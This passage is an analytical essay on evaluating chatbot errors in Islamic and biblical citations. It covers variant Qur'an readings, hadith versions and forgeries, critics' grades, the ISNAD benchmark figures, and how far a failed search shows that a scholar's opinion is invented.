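The obvious objection to this view is that leaving out a source doesn't make a statement false. A chatbot that correctly gives the Shafi'i rule on rain without mentioning the Shafi'is has not invented anything. If an evaluator counted the omission as a hallucination, a rate of 40% could describe either a model that made up 40 sayings in 100 answers or one that only left out 40 hadith numbers.

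*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* lists missing references under hallucination and calls them a form of "citation hallucination", although it says they are not necessarily factual hallucinations. By its standard, even Dar al-Ifta's ruling has incomplete citations, because it names the compilers of a hadith but does not give its number.

In one case from the same paper, two phones received broadly similar answers to the same question about faith, but the sources differed much more than the content. One answer cited recognised Islamic websites and hadith collections, while the other relied partly on social media and discussion forums. A checker who looked only at whether the statements were true might give both full marks.

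The reply is that readers often can't tell an unsourced truth from an invention. Compare these two sentences:

- Some jurists allow residents to combine both pairs of prayers in rain.
- Some jurists required residents to repeat the second prayer at home.

The first is true of the Shafi'is. The second is the made-up dissent from the specimen answer, without the mention of Damascus. A reader can't tell from the wording which one is invented, and even a jurist who has never heard of an opinion can't be sure that nobody held it.

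Evaluators also have a practical reason to count vague attributions as faults. If they penalise only statements they can prove false, a developer can improve a model's score by making its answers vaguer. A reader can look up a mistaken citation such as "Sahih al-Bukhari, 705" and correct it. If the model writes "a hadith says" instead, evaluators no longer count a mistake, but the reader is worse off because there is no reference to check.

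Demanding references also has a risk, because a model can easily produce something that looks like one. Meta AI gave the wrong chapter and verse for quotations that do appear in the Qur'an. A reference is useful only if it leads to the statement, so someone still has to check it.

The reply therefore shows that a missing source is a fault, but the omission doesn't make a true statement false. Evaluators should count missing sources and false statements separately. They should also treat an unnamed scholar as a more serious omission than a missing hadith number, because a reader can often find the number from the wording.

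### Lack of support and lack of authority

Dar al-Ifta has a further objection that better references would not answer. Its separate ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, says that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible, without a qualifier such as "entirely".

Part of the reasoning is again that the answers lack support. Dar al-Ifta says they may be right or wrong and rest on no sound method or knowledge of authoritative sources. A developer could in principle provide better support with a good library and careful citations.

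The remaining requirements concern the person who answers. A mufti must be a Muslim who is legally accountable, honest and upright. Dar al-Ifta, citing the medieval jurist Ibn al-Salah, adds that nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even one capable of independent legal reasoning. MuslimMatters writes that a scholar can answer for a ruling, withdraw it, or recognise that careless advice hurt someone.

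Religious officials often raise both objections together. Mustafa Abdel Karim, a member of the Grand Mufti's senior advisory committee, said on television in July 2026 that specialists have not necessarily reviewed all the data behind chatbots. He also said, according to Veto, that a fatwa needs a jurist who understands both the text and people's real circumstances. These objections are separate, since having specialists review the data would not make the chatbot a jurist.

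The distinction also explains why Dar al-Ifta can accept AI in other religious work. Dar al-Ifta's *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, on digital copies of the Qur'an and synthetic recitations, starts from the principle that things are permissible unless there is evidence against them. MuslimMatters reports that Dar al-Ifta allows these tools for legitimate educational purposes if qualified bodies review them for accuracy. People with the necessary knowledge then take responsibility for the result.

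The fault in "scholars have said" is therefore that it is unsupported. Most of Meta AI's verses were false, which is a different fault. A chatbot that issues a fatwa has a third, because it lacks the authority to rule even if every sentence in the fatwa is accurate. Suppose a chatbot told a worshipper to combine prayers tonight and correctly cited al-Nawawi by book and page. A checker could confirm the citation, but Dar al-Ifta would still object to the worshipper relying on the chatbot for the ruling.

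## Whether a quoted verse or hadith is false: wording, collection and authenticity

A quotation's wording, collection and authenticity need separate tests. When a checker can't find a quotation in its reference texts, this shows only that those texts don't contain those exact words. The model may have invented them, or they may come from another accepted reading of the Qur'an, another version of the same hadith, or a book the checker doesn't have. A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept a forgery, because a forged saying can match an old book word for word.

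### Accepted readings of the Qur'an

Muslims recite the first chapter of the Qur'an in every prayer. In verse 1:4, most of them call God *maalik* (owner or master) of the Day of Judgement. Many Muslims in North and West Africa say *malik* (king) instead, and both readings are correct.

The earliest copies of the Qur'an showed mainly consonants, so a reader could pronounce the letters m-l-k as *maalik* or *malik*. Students learned the pronunciation from reciters, and scholars later decided which traditions of recitation to accept. Ibn Mujahid, who worked in Baghdad in the tenth century, chose seven, and Ibn al-Jazari later argued for accepting three more. Most printed Qur'ans today have *maalik*, following the reciter Asim's reading as passed on by Hafs. Moroccan and Algerian copies usually have *malik*, following Nafi's reading as passed on by Warsh.

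If a chatbot quotes the verse with *malik* to an Algerian user, a checker that holds only the Hafs text could reject this correct quotation. In modern spelling, *maalik* has a fourth letter for the long vowel, so a program that compares letters would find one missing from the quotation. In the traditional Uthmani spelling, Hafs editions show the long vowel with a small mark above the line. A program that ignores such marks would accept the quotation, but only because it can't distinguish the two words.

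The verse number can differ as well. Hafs editions count the opening formula, "In the name of God", as verse 1 of this chapter. Warsh editions don't, so the words about the Day of Judgement are verse 3 rather than verse 4. A model that cites them as 1:3 is therefore wrong only by the Hafs count.

Ignoring the vowels would not solve the problem. Verse 5:6 tells believers to wash their faces and arms and wipe their heads before prayer, and then mentions their feet. Hafs reads "your feet" as *arjulakum*, which puts the feet with the parts to wash. Three of the seven reciters, Ibn Kathir, Abu Amr and Hamza, read *arjulikum*, which most naturally puts them with the head, among the parts to wipe. Twelver Shi'is wipe their feet. Sunni jurists accept the second reading too, but many take it to refer to wiping over leather socks.

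The two accepted readings of verse 5:6 differ by one vowel. The correct and incorrect versions of verse 9:3 also differ by one vowel, and the wrong one makes God disown his own Messenger. A program needs a list of the accepted readings because no general rule about vowels can distinguish an accepted variant from an error.

Mubarak and colleagues gave IslamicEval's teams one Qur'an text and counted wrong vowel marks as errors, so a fully marked quotation from another accepted reading could have lost a point. This probably affected few answers, because most Qur'anic text online follows the Hafs reading and models are likely to reproduce it. It would matter more for a chatbot built for Morocco, where a different reading is standard. Checking quotations against the other readings would be fairly simple, since the accepted readings are limited in number and the King Fahd Complex in Medina, the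 largest printer of the Qur'an, publishes several of them. The verse in the specimen answer about rain would still be false, because no accepted reading contains "except in hardship".

### Hadiths passed on by meaning

Hadiths have no such closed list. Many narrators passed on the Prophet's sayings in their own words, which hadith scholars call transmission by meaning, as distinct from transmission by exact wording. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts hadith criticism to AI systems and explains that critics often held transmission by meaning to a stricter standard because a narrator who reconstructs a saying has to understand it, not just remember it.

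Al-Bukhari's collection opens with a report from the caliph Umar: "Actions are only by intentions." Hadith 54 in the collection, also from Umar, reads "Actions are by intention", with a singular noun and no "only". It also includes a sentence about people who emigrate for the sake of God and his Messenger, which the first version lacks. A checker that accepted only one of these versions would reject an accurate quotation of the other.

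A model might also combine the two and write "Actions are only by intention." This is the wording in Muslim's collection, although it looks like a blend of two sources.

Differences of this kind can affect the law. Muslim's two versions of Ibn Abbas's report on combining prayers, one with "travel" and one with "rain", come through the same student, Sa'id ibn Jubayr. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, passed on the version with "travel" and said he thought it had been raining. If the version with "rain" is right, his explanation is impossible. The eleventh-century critic al-Bayhaqi thought "travel" was more likely to be the original.

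A checker whose database contained only one of these versions would wrongly reject the other. Accepting any similar wording would avoid that error but treat the two versions as interchangeable, though one supports combining prayers in rain much better than the other. An answer about rain that quotes this hadith should therefore identify the version, and ideally mention both.

Researchers have some of the material they need to compare versions of a hadith. The Hadith Knowledge Graph, an open database, has 20,745 groups, each containing the different narrations of one report from across the books. A program could accept a quotation that matches any version in the relevant group. Even a much smaller collection can preserve useful variants. For their separate contest on searching for answers, Mubarak and colleagues used an abridgement of al-Bukhari with 2,254 hadiths. Its medieval editor, al-Zabidi,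 removed repeated reports unless they added something useful.

Some quotations will match no version but still give the right meaning. Ibn al-Salah, who wrote a standard handbook of hadith study in the thirteenth century, says that scholars disagreed about whether a narrator may transmit a hadith's meaning without its exact words, but that nobody may change the wording of a written book and present the result as its text. By that sensible standard, if a chatbot puts words in quotation marks and credits them to al-Bukhari, the quotation is false unless his book contains those words, however close the meaning. A paraphrase such as "the Prophet taught that intentions decide the worth of actions" only has to get the meaning right. Narrators who were unsure of the exact words often added "or as he said", and a chatbot could do the same.

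### Translations, canons and manuscripts of the Bible

English translations of the Bible can word the same verse differently. The King James Version begins Psalm 23 with "The Lord is my shepherd; I shall not want," where the New International Version has "I lack nothing." Both translate the same Hebrew, but a checker that held only one translation would reject an accurate quotation from the other.

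Religions sometimes disagree about how to translate a verse. In Isaiah 7:14, the King James Version says that "a virgin shall conceive", which Christians have traditionally understood as a prophecy about Mary. Jewish translations usually have "young woman", as does the New Revised Standard Version, which many churches use. An evaluator who marked either quotation wrong would be taking a side without examining the Hebrew. If an answer names its translation, the evaluator can check the quotation against it. Otherwise, the fair test is whether any recognised translation has those words.

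The books of the Bible also vary between churches. Protestant Bibles have 66 books and Catholic Bibles 73, while the Ethiopian Orthodox Church traditionally counts 81. Catholics and Orthodox Christians accept the book of Tobit, which includes the instruction not to do to anyone what you yourself hate (4:15). A program that searched a Protestant Bible for this verse wouldn't find it and might report it as invented. Numbering causes the same problem as in the Qur'an, because Psalm 23 is Psalm 22 in the Greek Bible and in older Catholic translations.

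A passage can also be in most printed Bibles but not in the oldest manuscripts. In John 8, Jesus tells people who want to stone an adulteress that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus, two important fourth-century manuscripts, do not contain the story. Most scholars think a later copyist added it to John's gospel, and modern editions usually print it with a note. Acts 8:37 is in the King James Version, but many modern translations skip from verse 36 to verse 38 and put verse 37 in a footnote.

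A model that quotes either passage accurately has not hallucinated, but it would make a factual error if it claimed that all the early manuscripts contain it. A match with the printed text doesn't settle whether Jesus said the words about the first stone, and historians and believers may answer that question differently.

Researchers have measured how well models remember the Bible, though less directly than the IslamicEval annotators measured quotations from the Qur'an. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the sizes of 56 models from how well they remember the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. The researchers chose these texts because preliminary tests showed that one of the models had memorised them well. They gave each model the opening of a passage and recorded how often it predicted the next piece of text correctly. The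 openings were between 4 and 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and longer ones generally brought little improvement.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that several of the tested models had memorised a King James quotation from Deuteronomy.

These results suggest that models can often continue a familiar passage, but they don't show how often a chatbot misquotes the Bible when a user asks, for instance, what it says about debt. To answer, the chatbot would have to find a suitable verse, reproduce it in one translation and give the right reference. A model that has memorised Psalm 23 could still fail at this with a verse from Chronicles, so it is too early to say that models quote the Bible more reliably than the Qur'an.

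### Hadiths outside the six books

IslamicEval's annotators used six hadith collections, those of al-Bukhari, Muslim, Abu Dawud, al-Tirmidhi, al-Nasa'i and Ibn Majah. None of these men claimed to have written down everything the Prophet said. Al-Bukhari reportedly said he left out some sound hadiths to keep his book from becoming too long.

The familiar saying "I was sent only to perfect good character" isn't in any of the six collections. But Ahmad ibn Hanbal recorded it in his *Musnad*, a much larger collection, and al-Bukhari recorded it in *al-Adab al-Mufrad*, his separate book on manners. Malik has a similar version in his *Muwatta*, which is older than all six. A checker limited to the six collections would not find the saying, and an evaluator who took this as proof of invention would wrongly accuse the model of making it up.

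Larger reference collections already exist. *Sanadset 650K* (Mghari, Bouras and El Hibaoui, 2022) contains 650,986 records from 926 historical books, and the Hadith Knowledge Graph contains 715,790 hadiths from 425 collections. The LK Corpus, a widely used dataset of the six books, has about 34,000. The two larger collections repeat many sayings, because compilers recorded a saying again for each chain of transmission, but they still contain a great deal that the six books leave out.

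*Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (Haque and Islam, 2026) reviews the field and finds that researchers still rely on narrow collections, with important gaps beyond the six books, and that few studies have had experts check the results. The review credits *Sanadset 650K* with revealing variation in the structure of hadiths that tests on the standard books had long hidden. A method that works on al-Bukhari's regular format may fail on a book with a less consistent format.

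Shi'i Muslims have their own hadith collections. Twelver Shi'is, the largest group, rely mainly on four. The best known is al-Kulayni's *al-Kafi*, from the tenth century. These books also contain many sayings of the Imams, the descendants of the Prophet whom Shi'is regard as his rightful successors. One report in *al-Kafi* says that the Prophet combined the noon and afternoon prayers in congregation, without any special cause, to make things easier for his community. A Shi'i who asked about combining prayers because of rain might expect this hadith in the answer, but a checker who consulted only Sunni books would call it invented.

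Shi'i critics also grade narrators by different standards. Sanad Check's *Our Methodology*, which describes an app for checking Shi'i hadith chains, lists four categories: reliable, good, acceptable and weak. In Twelver usage, "acceptable" covers non-Twelver narrators whom critics trusted. The same narrator could therefore receive different grades in Sunni and Shi'i reference works, so a checker needs to know which tradition the answer represents.

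A larger library makes it safer to conclude that a model invented a hadith that isn't in it, but a hadith's presence in the library doesn't prove it genuine. Some old books deliberately record forgeries, with full chains of transmission, to warn people about them. A program that treated all 926 books as equally authoritative could approve a saying that a critic had recorded as a forgery.

### Invented and spurious hadiths

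An invented hadith comes from the model and is in no collection, while a spurious hadith is one that people circulated and critics judged forged, often many centuries ago. Both falsely credit words to the Prophet. An evaluator can show that a hadith is invented only by searching widely and finding nothing, but can show that one is spurious by finding the saying and the critics' verdicts on it.

Hadith critics reached those verdicts by first demanding a source for the report, then judging its reliability, and finally looking for corroboration, according to Yaqeen Institute's *Authenticating hadith and the history of hadith criticism*. This method took its full form in the mid-eighth century, with critics such as Malik and Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj.

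Critics judged a narrator mainly by comparing his reports with those of reliable people who had studied with the same teachers. Islamic Origins, a website on early Islamic history, gives a hypothetical example from the tenth-century critic Ibn Hibban. In it, Hammad ibn Salama reports a hadith from Ayyub, who got it from Ibn Sirin, who got it from the companion Abu Hurayra. A critic would check whether Ayyub's other students also reported it. If Hammad often reported things from Ayyub that none of them knew, the critic would begin to doubt him.

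Agreement from other chatbots is weak evidence for a hadith that a chatbot quotes, because they may all have learned the same mistake from the same websites. Hadith critics faced a similar problem when several chains of transmission looked independent but all passed through one narrator, and they treated those chains as a single source at that point. Raja's software for tracing claims, ISNAD, applies the same principle to AI systems, but it cannot detect errors that different models share because of their training data.

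A program can recognise spurious hadiths more easily than ones a chatbot has invented, because scholars have listed many of the spurious ones. *Fabricating Holiness* (2025), a study of religious misinformation on Arabic social media, describes MAHADDAT, a dataset of about 2,400 fabricated hadiths from Islamic websites. If a chatbot's quotation matches an entry, a checker can report that it is a known forgery rather than "not found". According to the study, most research on automatic authentication uses texts from books, but people need to authenticate hadiths they see in social media posts, news articles and speeches. Chatbot answers are similar to these sources because they too can garble a hadith or leave out its chain of narrators.

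### "Seek knowledge even unto China"

"Seek knowledge even unto China" is one of the most popular sayings in speeches about Islam and education. A longer version adds that seeking knowledge is a duty for every Muslim. None of the six Sunni collections includes the part about China, and critics have discussed it for more than a thousand years without agreeing on how authentic it is.

| Critic | Verdict on the saying |
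|---|---|
| al-Uqayli (d. 934) | Only Abu Atika is known to have passed on the words about China, and his reports are worthless |
| Ibn Hibban (d. 965) | False and without any basis |
| al-Bayhaqi (d. 1066) | The text is well known but its chain is weak, as are all the others |
| Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201) | Forged; he included it in his book of forgeries |
| al-Suyuti (d. 1505) | Objected to Ibn al-Jawzi's verdict and cited other chains |
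| al-Albani (d. 1999) | False |

The main chain runs through Abu Atika, who claimed to have heard the saying from the Prophet's companion Anas ibn Malik. Al-Bukhari and others rejected Abu Atika's reports. The additional chains that al-Suyuti cited also have serious problems, because critics accused narrators in them of lying. None of these six critics considered the saying sound, so the disagreement is mainly about whether it is very weak or an outright forgery.

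The words about the duty to seek knowledge have a better reputation. Ibn Majah's collection includes them without the part about China, and the fourteenth-century critic al-Mizzi thought that their many chains of transmission together raised them to the grade of good. A chatbot that applied this verdict to the longer version would wrongly extend it to the part about China.

A chatbot answer that calls the saying a sound hadith misstates what critics have found. Calling it weak matches al-Bayhaqi's judgment, and calling it forged matches Ibn al-Jawzi's. An answer that introduces it with only "The Prophet said" is misleading, because it presents as fact a saying that every critic in the table except al-Suyuti rejected or considered weak, and al-Suyuti's defence fell well short of calling it sound. But the model did not invent the saying, and an annotator who could only write "Wrong" would put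 it in the same category as a hadith that the model did invent.

Multiple-choice tests also have difficulty with hadiths that critics grade differently. *IslamicMMLU* includes about 1,000 questions that ask a model to grade a hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. For the saying about China, both "weak" and "fabricated" would be defensible, but only one option could be marked correct. A question that named the critic, such as "How did Ibn al-Jawzi grade this hadith?", would have one answer, just as a question about a legal ruling does when it names a school. Some of the data for such questions is available in quranlab, a hadith dataset that lists several critics' verdicts on hadiths in collections such as al-Tirmidhi's.

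Abdelaal and colleagues also removed the chain of narrators from each hadith before writing their questions, so that the names would not reveal the collection. The questions about grades therefore lack most of the evidence a critic would use. A model can still answer them correctly if it has memorized the grade, but the test can't show whether it could judge a chain.

### What the ISNAD figures compare

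If critics judged hadiths by rules, a program might be able to use those rules to grade every chain of narrators. Raja built ISNAD to do something similar for claims in AI systems. A claim may pass through a program that extracts text from a document, a model that summarises the text and another that writes the answer. ISNAD treats each program or model as a narrator, grades its reliability, and gives the whole chain the lowest grade.

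*Grading the Narrators* tests the idea on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, not on hadiths. Raja corrupted some of the claims and assigned them to four programs with known error rates. ISNAD identified one unreliable program, which corrupted 15% of its claims, but missed the worst, at 18%, because it had checked too few of that program's claims to grade it. None of the claims that ISNAD allowed through was corrupted, but it allowed only 4.8% of claims through in the main comparison, so this is weak evidence of how useful the method would be.

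A separate benchmark, ISNAD-Bench, uses real hadith chains. Raja reports its results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. Suppose two critics each judge 100 narrators, and each calls 70 reliable and 30 weak. They agree on 80, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, they would both say "reliable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "weak" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

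| What the figure compares | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| ISNAD's chain grades and those of a fixed set of rules, with three grades | 0.871 |
| The same, with five grades | 0.867 |
| The same as the first, with a more lenient setting | 0.761 |
| ISNAD's chain grades after shuffling the narrators' ranks | −0.007 |
| Different critics' grades for the same narrators | 0.331 |

The 0.871, which covers 575,060 chains, shows how closely ISNAD reproduces the fixed rules. A high score is expected because both use much the same information. The fixed rules are based on the twelve ranks into which Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century critic, sorted narrators, and ISNAD also starts from the narrators' ranks. Raja explicitly rejects the interpretation that ISNAD agrees with hadith scholars far better than they agree with one another. The shuffled version scores about zero, which confirms that the agreement depends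 on the ranks but doesn't show that either set of rules gives the verdict a critic would give.

The 0.331 figure compares grades for individual narrators, not for chains, so it is not an upper limit on what a program that grades chains could score. It does show how much critics disagreed about the narrators. The Hadith Knowledge Graph, which supplied the data, records 127,863 judgements of narrators by 1,015 critics. Under a weakest-link rule, one disputed narrator can change a chain from sound to weak. An answer that calls a hadith sound without naming who graded it hides this disagreement.

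Raja also had to decide which ISNAD grade matched each of Ibn Hajar's ranks, and no outside specialist had reviewed his choices when he released the benchmark's data. Some ranks are hard to match. No single grade can express the sixth, for example, which is for narrators whose reports are acceptable if someone else confirms them and weak otherwise.

A hadith may not be genuine even if its chain gets a perfect grade. ISNAD-Bench does not examine the matn, and the software does not look for the hidden defects that critics sometimes found in chains that seemed sound. A language model could invent a saying and attach one of al-Bukhari's best chains to it, and every narrator would be reliable. In a famous story, scholars in Baghdad tested al-Bukhari by reading him a hundred hadiths with their chains switched, and he restored each chain to its own text. A checker likewise has to confirm that the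 chain belongs to the quoted text.

### When a faulty grade is a factual error

The Prophet may have said the words of a hadith graded weak, because the grade means only that the chain of transmission does not meet the critics' requirements. Many jurists, including al-Nawawi, allowed preachers to cite weak hadiths to encourage good deeds, but not to establish what is lawful. Other scholars were stricter. Al-Nawawi also wanted writers to introduce a weak hadith with "it is reported" instead of "the Prophet said". This convention would suit a chatbot, which could then include a weak hadith without presenting it as authentic.

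Dar al-Ifta, for example, quotes a hadith against explaining the Qur'an from mere opinion. Al-Tirmidhi noted criticism of one of its narrators, and al-Albani graded it weak. Dar al-Ifta did not misquote anything by citing it, but a chatbot that called it sound would need to name a hadith scholar who judged it so.

Critics disagree about a saying in Abu Dawud's collection that, of all lawful things, God hates divorce the most. Al-Hakim, a critic who died in 1014, graded a version of it sound. A century earlier, Abu Hatim al-Razi thought the correct chain of transmission stopped at a man who had never met the Prophet, which would make the saying weak. A chatbot can truthfully report either verdict, as long as it doesn't present that verdict as the only one.

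| Case | Example | Is it a factual error? | What a truthful answer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by the model | Meta AI's three hadiths about the missed night prayer | Yes, even if the advice is right | It would leave them out and quote the genuine hadith in Muslim's collection |
| Forged but presented as sound | "Seek knowledge even unto China", introduced as a sound hadith | Yes; it misstates the critics' verdicts | "This is a popular saying, but Ibn al-Jawzi judged it forged and al-Bayhaqi called its chains weak" |
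| Weak | The hadith about explaining the Qur'an from opinion | No, if the answer quotes it accurately and doesn't call it sound; leaving out the grade is an omission | "Al-Tirmidhi reports this, but some critics faulted one of its narrators" |
| Disputed | The hadith about divorce | Only if the answer claims that critics agree or gives a critic the wrong verdict | "Al-Hakim graded this sound, but Abu Hatim found a gap in the chain" |

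## Whether a scholar or school ever held the view attributed to it

A checker can compare a quotation with a book word by word, but chatbots usually report legal opinions in their own words. "Abu Hanifa did not allow it" may summarise a page in a Hanafi manual or have no source at all. To find out, the checker has to look for a passage that supports it. One such passage can prove that the view exists, but proving that nobody held it is much harder.

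### Four ways to get an attribution wrong

These made-up statements about combining prayers in rain contain four different faults.

| Fault | Made-up example | Where a checker would look |
|---|---|---|
| The scholar or book does not exist | "In his *Book of Rain*, Abu Salim al-Dimashqi required residents to repeat the second prayer" | Biographical dictionaries and library catalogues |
| A real scholar did not hold the view | "Al-Nawawi forbade combining prayers in rain" | His own books, which permit it |
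| The view belongs to another school | "Hanafis let residents combine both pairs of prayers" | Hanafi law books |
| Scholars did not agree | "All jurists accept rain as a reason" | Any Hanafi manual that covers the point |

A book missing from every library may still have existed. Ibn al-Nadim, a bookseller in tenth-century Baghdad, catalogued thousands of books, most of them now lost. The contents of a lost book survive only through later authors who quoted it, so a chatbot that describes them should be able to name one of those authors.

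Scholars and books that share a name can also be confused. *IslamicLegalBench*, a test of models' knowledge of Islamic law, draws on two books known as *al-Kafi*: al-Kulayni's collection of Shi'i hadiths and a Maliki law manual by Ibn Abd al-Barr. It also draws on the fatwas of the Maliki jurist Ibn Rushd (d. 1126), whose grandson of the same name, the philosopher Averroes, wrote a better-known comparison of the schools of law. A checker who searched only for "Ibn Rushd" could confirm an opinion attributed to one man from a book by the other.

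Atif and colleagues asked models for the rulings of named schools, and most of the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU* do the same. Neither set of results shows how often a model makes up a scholar or a view.

### False consensus

Sunni jurists treat consensus as a source of law, so a false claim of consensus in a chatbot's answer leaves out the minority view and also makes the question look settled. A checker can disprove the claim by finding one genuine dissenter.

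Whether a claim of scholarly agreement is accurate depends on whose agreement is meant. All four Sunni schools count three divorces pronounced at once as three, which ends the marriage irrevocably, but Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, counted them as one. It is therefore accurate to say that the four schools agree, but not that no scholar has ever disagreed.

Respected books can also overstate agreement. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist from Spain, compiled a book of points he believed scholars agreed on, and Ibn Taymiyya wrote a critique listing disagreements that Ibn Hazm had missed. Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly said that anyone who claims a consensus is lying, because people may have disagreed without that person knowing. He preferred to say "we know of no disagreement", and this wording would also be suitable for a chatbot's answers.

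An invented dissent causes the opposite harm by making a settled question look open. A user who wants an easier rule may then choose an opinion that no jurist ever gave.

### Found, contradicted or not found

A checker should first work out exactly who is supposed to have held the view. The search can then have three outcomes.

**Found** means that the scholar states the view in a surviving text, or that a reliable author reports it. The checker has to read the surrounding page, because jurists often quote an opponent before answering him. The eleventh-century Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi regularly gives al-Shafi'i's opinion to argue against it. A program that only matched text could find a Shafi'i ruling in his book and credit it to the Hanafis.

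**Contradicted** means the source covers the point and gives a different view. Hanafi manuals contradict the claim that "the Hanafi school allows residents to combine prayers in rain", but not the narrower claim that "some Hanafis allow it", which one passage from one Hanafi jurist would prove.

**Not found** means the checker found neither support nor a contradiction. The checker should say which sources they searched, because finding nothing in six Shafi'i manuals is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in any of the major legal encyclopaedias.

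The dissent from Damascus in the specimen answer belongs in this group, and as worded, it is hard to rule out. Early Syria had its own school of law, which followed the jurist al-Awza'i (d. 774). Other schools later replaced it, and most of his writings are lost. His opinions survive mainly in other jurists' books, so a search could easily miss a real view from early Damascus.

### What a failed search is worth

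A simple formula gives the probability that a view is real after a search has failed to find it:

P(real | not found) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability, before the search, that the scholar or school held the view, and c is the probability that the search would find the view if they did.

Suppose a checker has 100 attributions, half of them real (p = 0.5). A search that finds 90% of real views (c = 0.9) will find 45 of the 50 real ones and none of the 50 invented ones. Of the 55 it doesn't find, five are real, or about 9%. If the search finds only half of the real views (c = 0.5), 25 of the 75 it doesn't find are real, or 33%.

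The result also depends heavily on p:

| Probability before the search | After a search with c = 0.5 | After a search with c = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 47% |

If a leading model attributes a common opinion to a well-known jurist, the probability p that the attribution is correct may be around 0.9 before any search, and even a thorough search that finds nothing leaves the odds almost even. The same failed search is strong evidence against the attribution when a weak model reports an unusual opinion.

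The formula assumes that a search never "finds" an invented view, which would not hold for a program that accepts loosely similar passages. The formula also assumes that p and c fit the kind of claim in question, rather than being averages for all of Islamic law. No search can find a real opinion that nobody wrote down or that survives in no book, so the value of c has to allow for such cases.

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches with c = 0.5 would reduce the 33% to 20%. Two programs that search the same digital library will mostly miss the same views, so the second adds little.

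An evaluator can estimate c by searching for opinions already known to be real and counting how many turn up. The estimate will differ between schools. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub and colleagues) reports that some Shi'i and Zahiri works were harder to get in machine-readable form than those of the larger Sunni schools. (The Zahiris are a small Sunni school that survives mainly in books.) A failed digital search is therefore weaker evidence against the existence of a Zahiri opinion than of a Hanafi one.

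Asking a scholar is also an imperfect form of search. Gaben and colleagues had three professors of Islamic studies answer 42 open questions from memory, with no books or search engines, and their average score was 0.748 out of 1. The questions covered seven fields, so a specialist would probably do better in their own. Even so, when a scholar has never heard of an opinion, there is reason to look further before concluding that no one held it.

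### When a scholar held more than one view

A passage that contradicts an attribution may not show that the attribution is false, because some jurists changed their minds. Al-Shafi'i taught in Iraq and then in Egypt, where he revised many of his rulings. His followers distinguish his earlier doctrine from his later one and normally follow the later one.

The Shafi'i school usually follows al-Shafi'i's later doctrine over his earlier one, but it makes exceptions, including one about the sunset prayer. In his later doctrine, al-Shafi'i said the time for this prayer lasts only long enough to prepare for it and perform it. In his earlier doctrine, he said it lasts until the red glow leaves the sky. Al-Nawawi records both positions in *Minhaj al-Talibin* and prefers the earlier. A chatbot could truthfully credit al-Shafi'i with either opinion, but only the longer period is the school's accepted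 position.

Ahmad ibn Hanbal's legal opinions come mainly from notes his students took against his wishes, and their reports sometimes conflict. According to the better-known report, he required worshippers to recite the opening chapter of the Qur'an in prayer, but Ibn Qudamah also records a report that he accepted any verse. The claim that Ahmad accepted any verse therefore has a source, but it is wrong to attribute that view to the Hanbali school. Al-Mardawi, a fifteenth-century Hanbali, wrote a long book, *al-Insaf*, to sort out which of the competing opinions the school should follow.

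Later jurists also inferred rulings for a school's founder, sometimes by extending his ruling on one case to a similar case he had not ruled on. Al-Nawawi thought that such a ruling should not be attributed to al-Shafi'i himself, because al-Shafi'i might have pointed out a difference between the two cases if asked. A chatbot that applies al-Shafi'i's principles to cryptocurrency and writes "al-Shafi'i held" makes this mistake, even if its reasoning is good.

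One question that Gaben and colleagues wrote handles the problem well. It asks whether jurists must follow a companion's statement about an act of worship that reasoning by analogy can't explain, and requests the position that leading Shafi'i scholars "derived from" al-Shafi'i's later doctrine. One option treats such statements as binding, as an exception to his general rule, while another applies the rule without exceptions. The wording attributes the inference to the scholars, without claiming that al-Shafi'i stated it.

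Views attributed to the Hanafi school can also be hard to check because Abu Hanifa often disagreed with his two most important students, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani. One question in *IslamicLegalBench* is about contracts for made-to-order goods. According to the reference answer, Abu Hanifa allowed them under specific conditions, while both students allowed them more broadly and let the buyer accept or refuse the goods on seeing them. An answer that gives "the Hanafi view" without naming a jurist could mean either position. A checker who found only one of them might wrongly conclude that the model had invented the other.

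### Why the Mishnah records rejected opinions

In the early third century, the rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, the founding text of rabbinic law, faced the related question of why they should preserve an individual's opinion when the law follows the majority.

According to tractate Eduyot 1:5, a later court may prefer an individual's opinion and rely on it. Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* and Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* translate this point similarly. The passage adds that a court cannot set aside another court's decision unless it is greater in both wisdom and number.

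Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason in the next passage, in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*. If someone claims to have received a tradition, others can reply that he heard the rejected opinion of a particular individual. Recording the rejected opinion prevents people from mistaking it for the law.

Both reasons depend on an accurate record. A court could rely on a minority opinion that a chatbot invented, or lose an option because the chatbot left out a real one. Rabbi Judah's reason also shows that finding a source is not always enough, because an answer should say both who held the view and that the majority rejected it.

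The Mishnah often names the dissenter, so it would be easy to write test questions such as "Who disagreed with the majority in this passage?" Such tests of language models seem to be scarce, so there is little basis for saying how often models invent rabbinic opinions.

### How *IslamicLegalBench* defines hallucination

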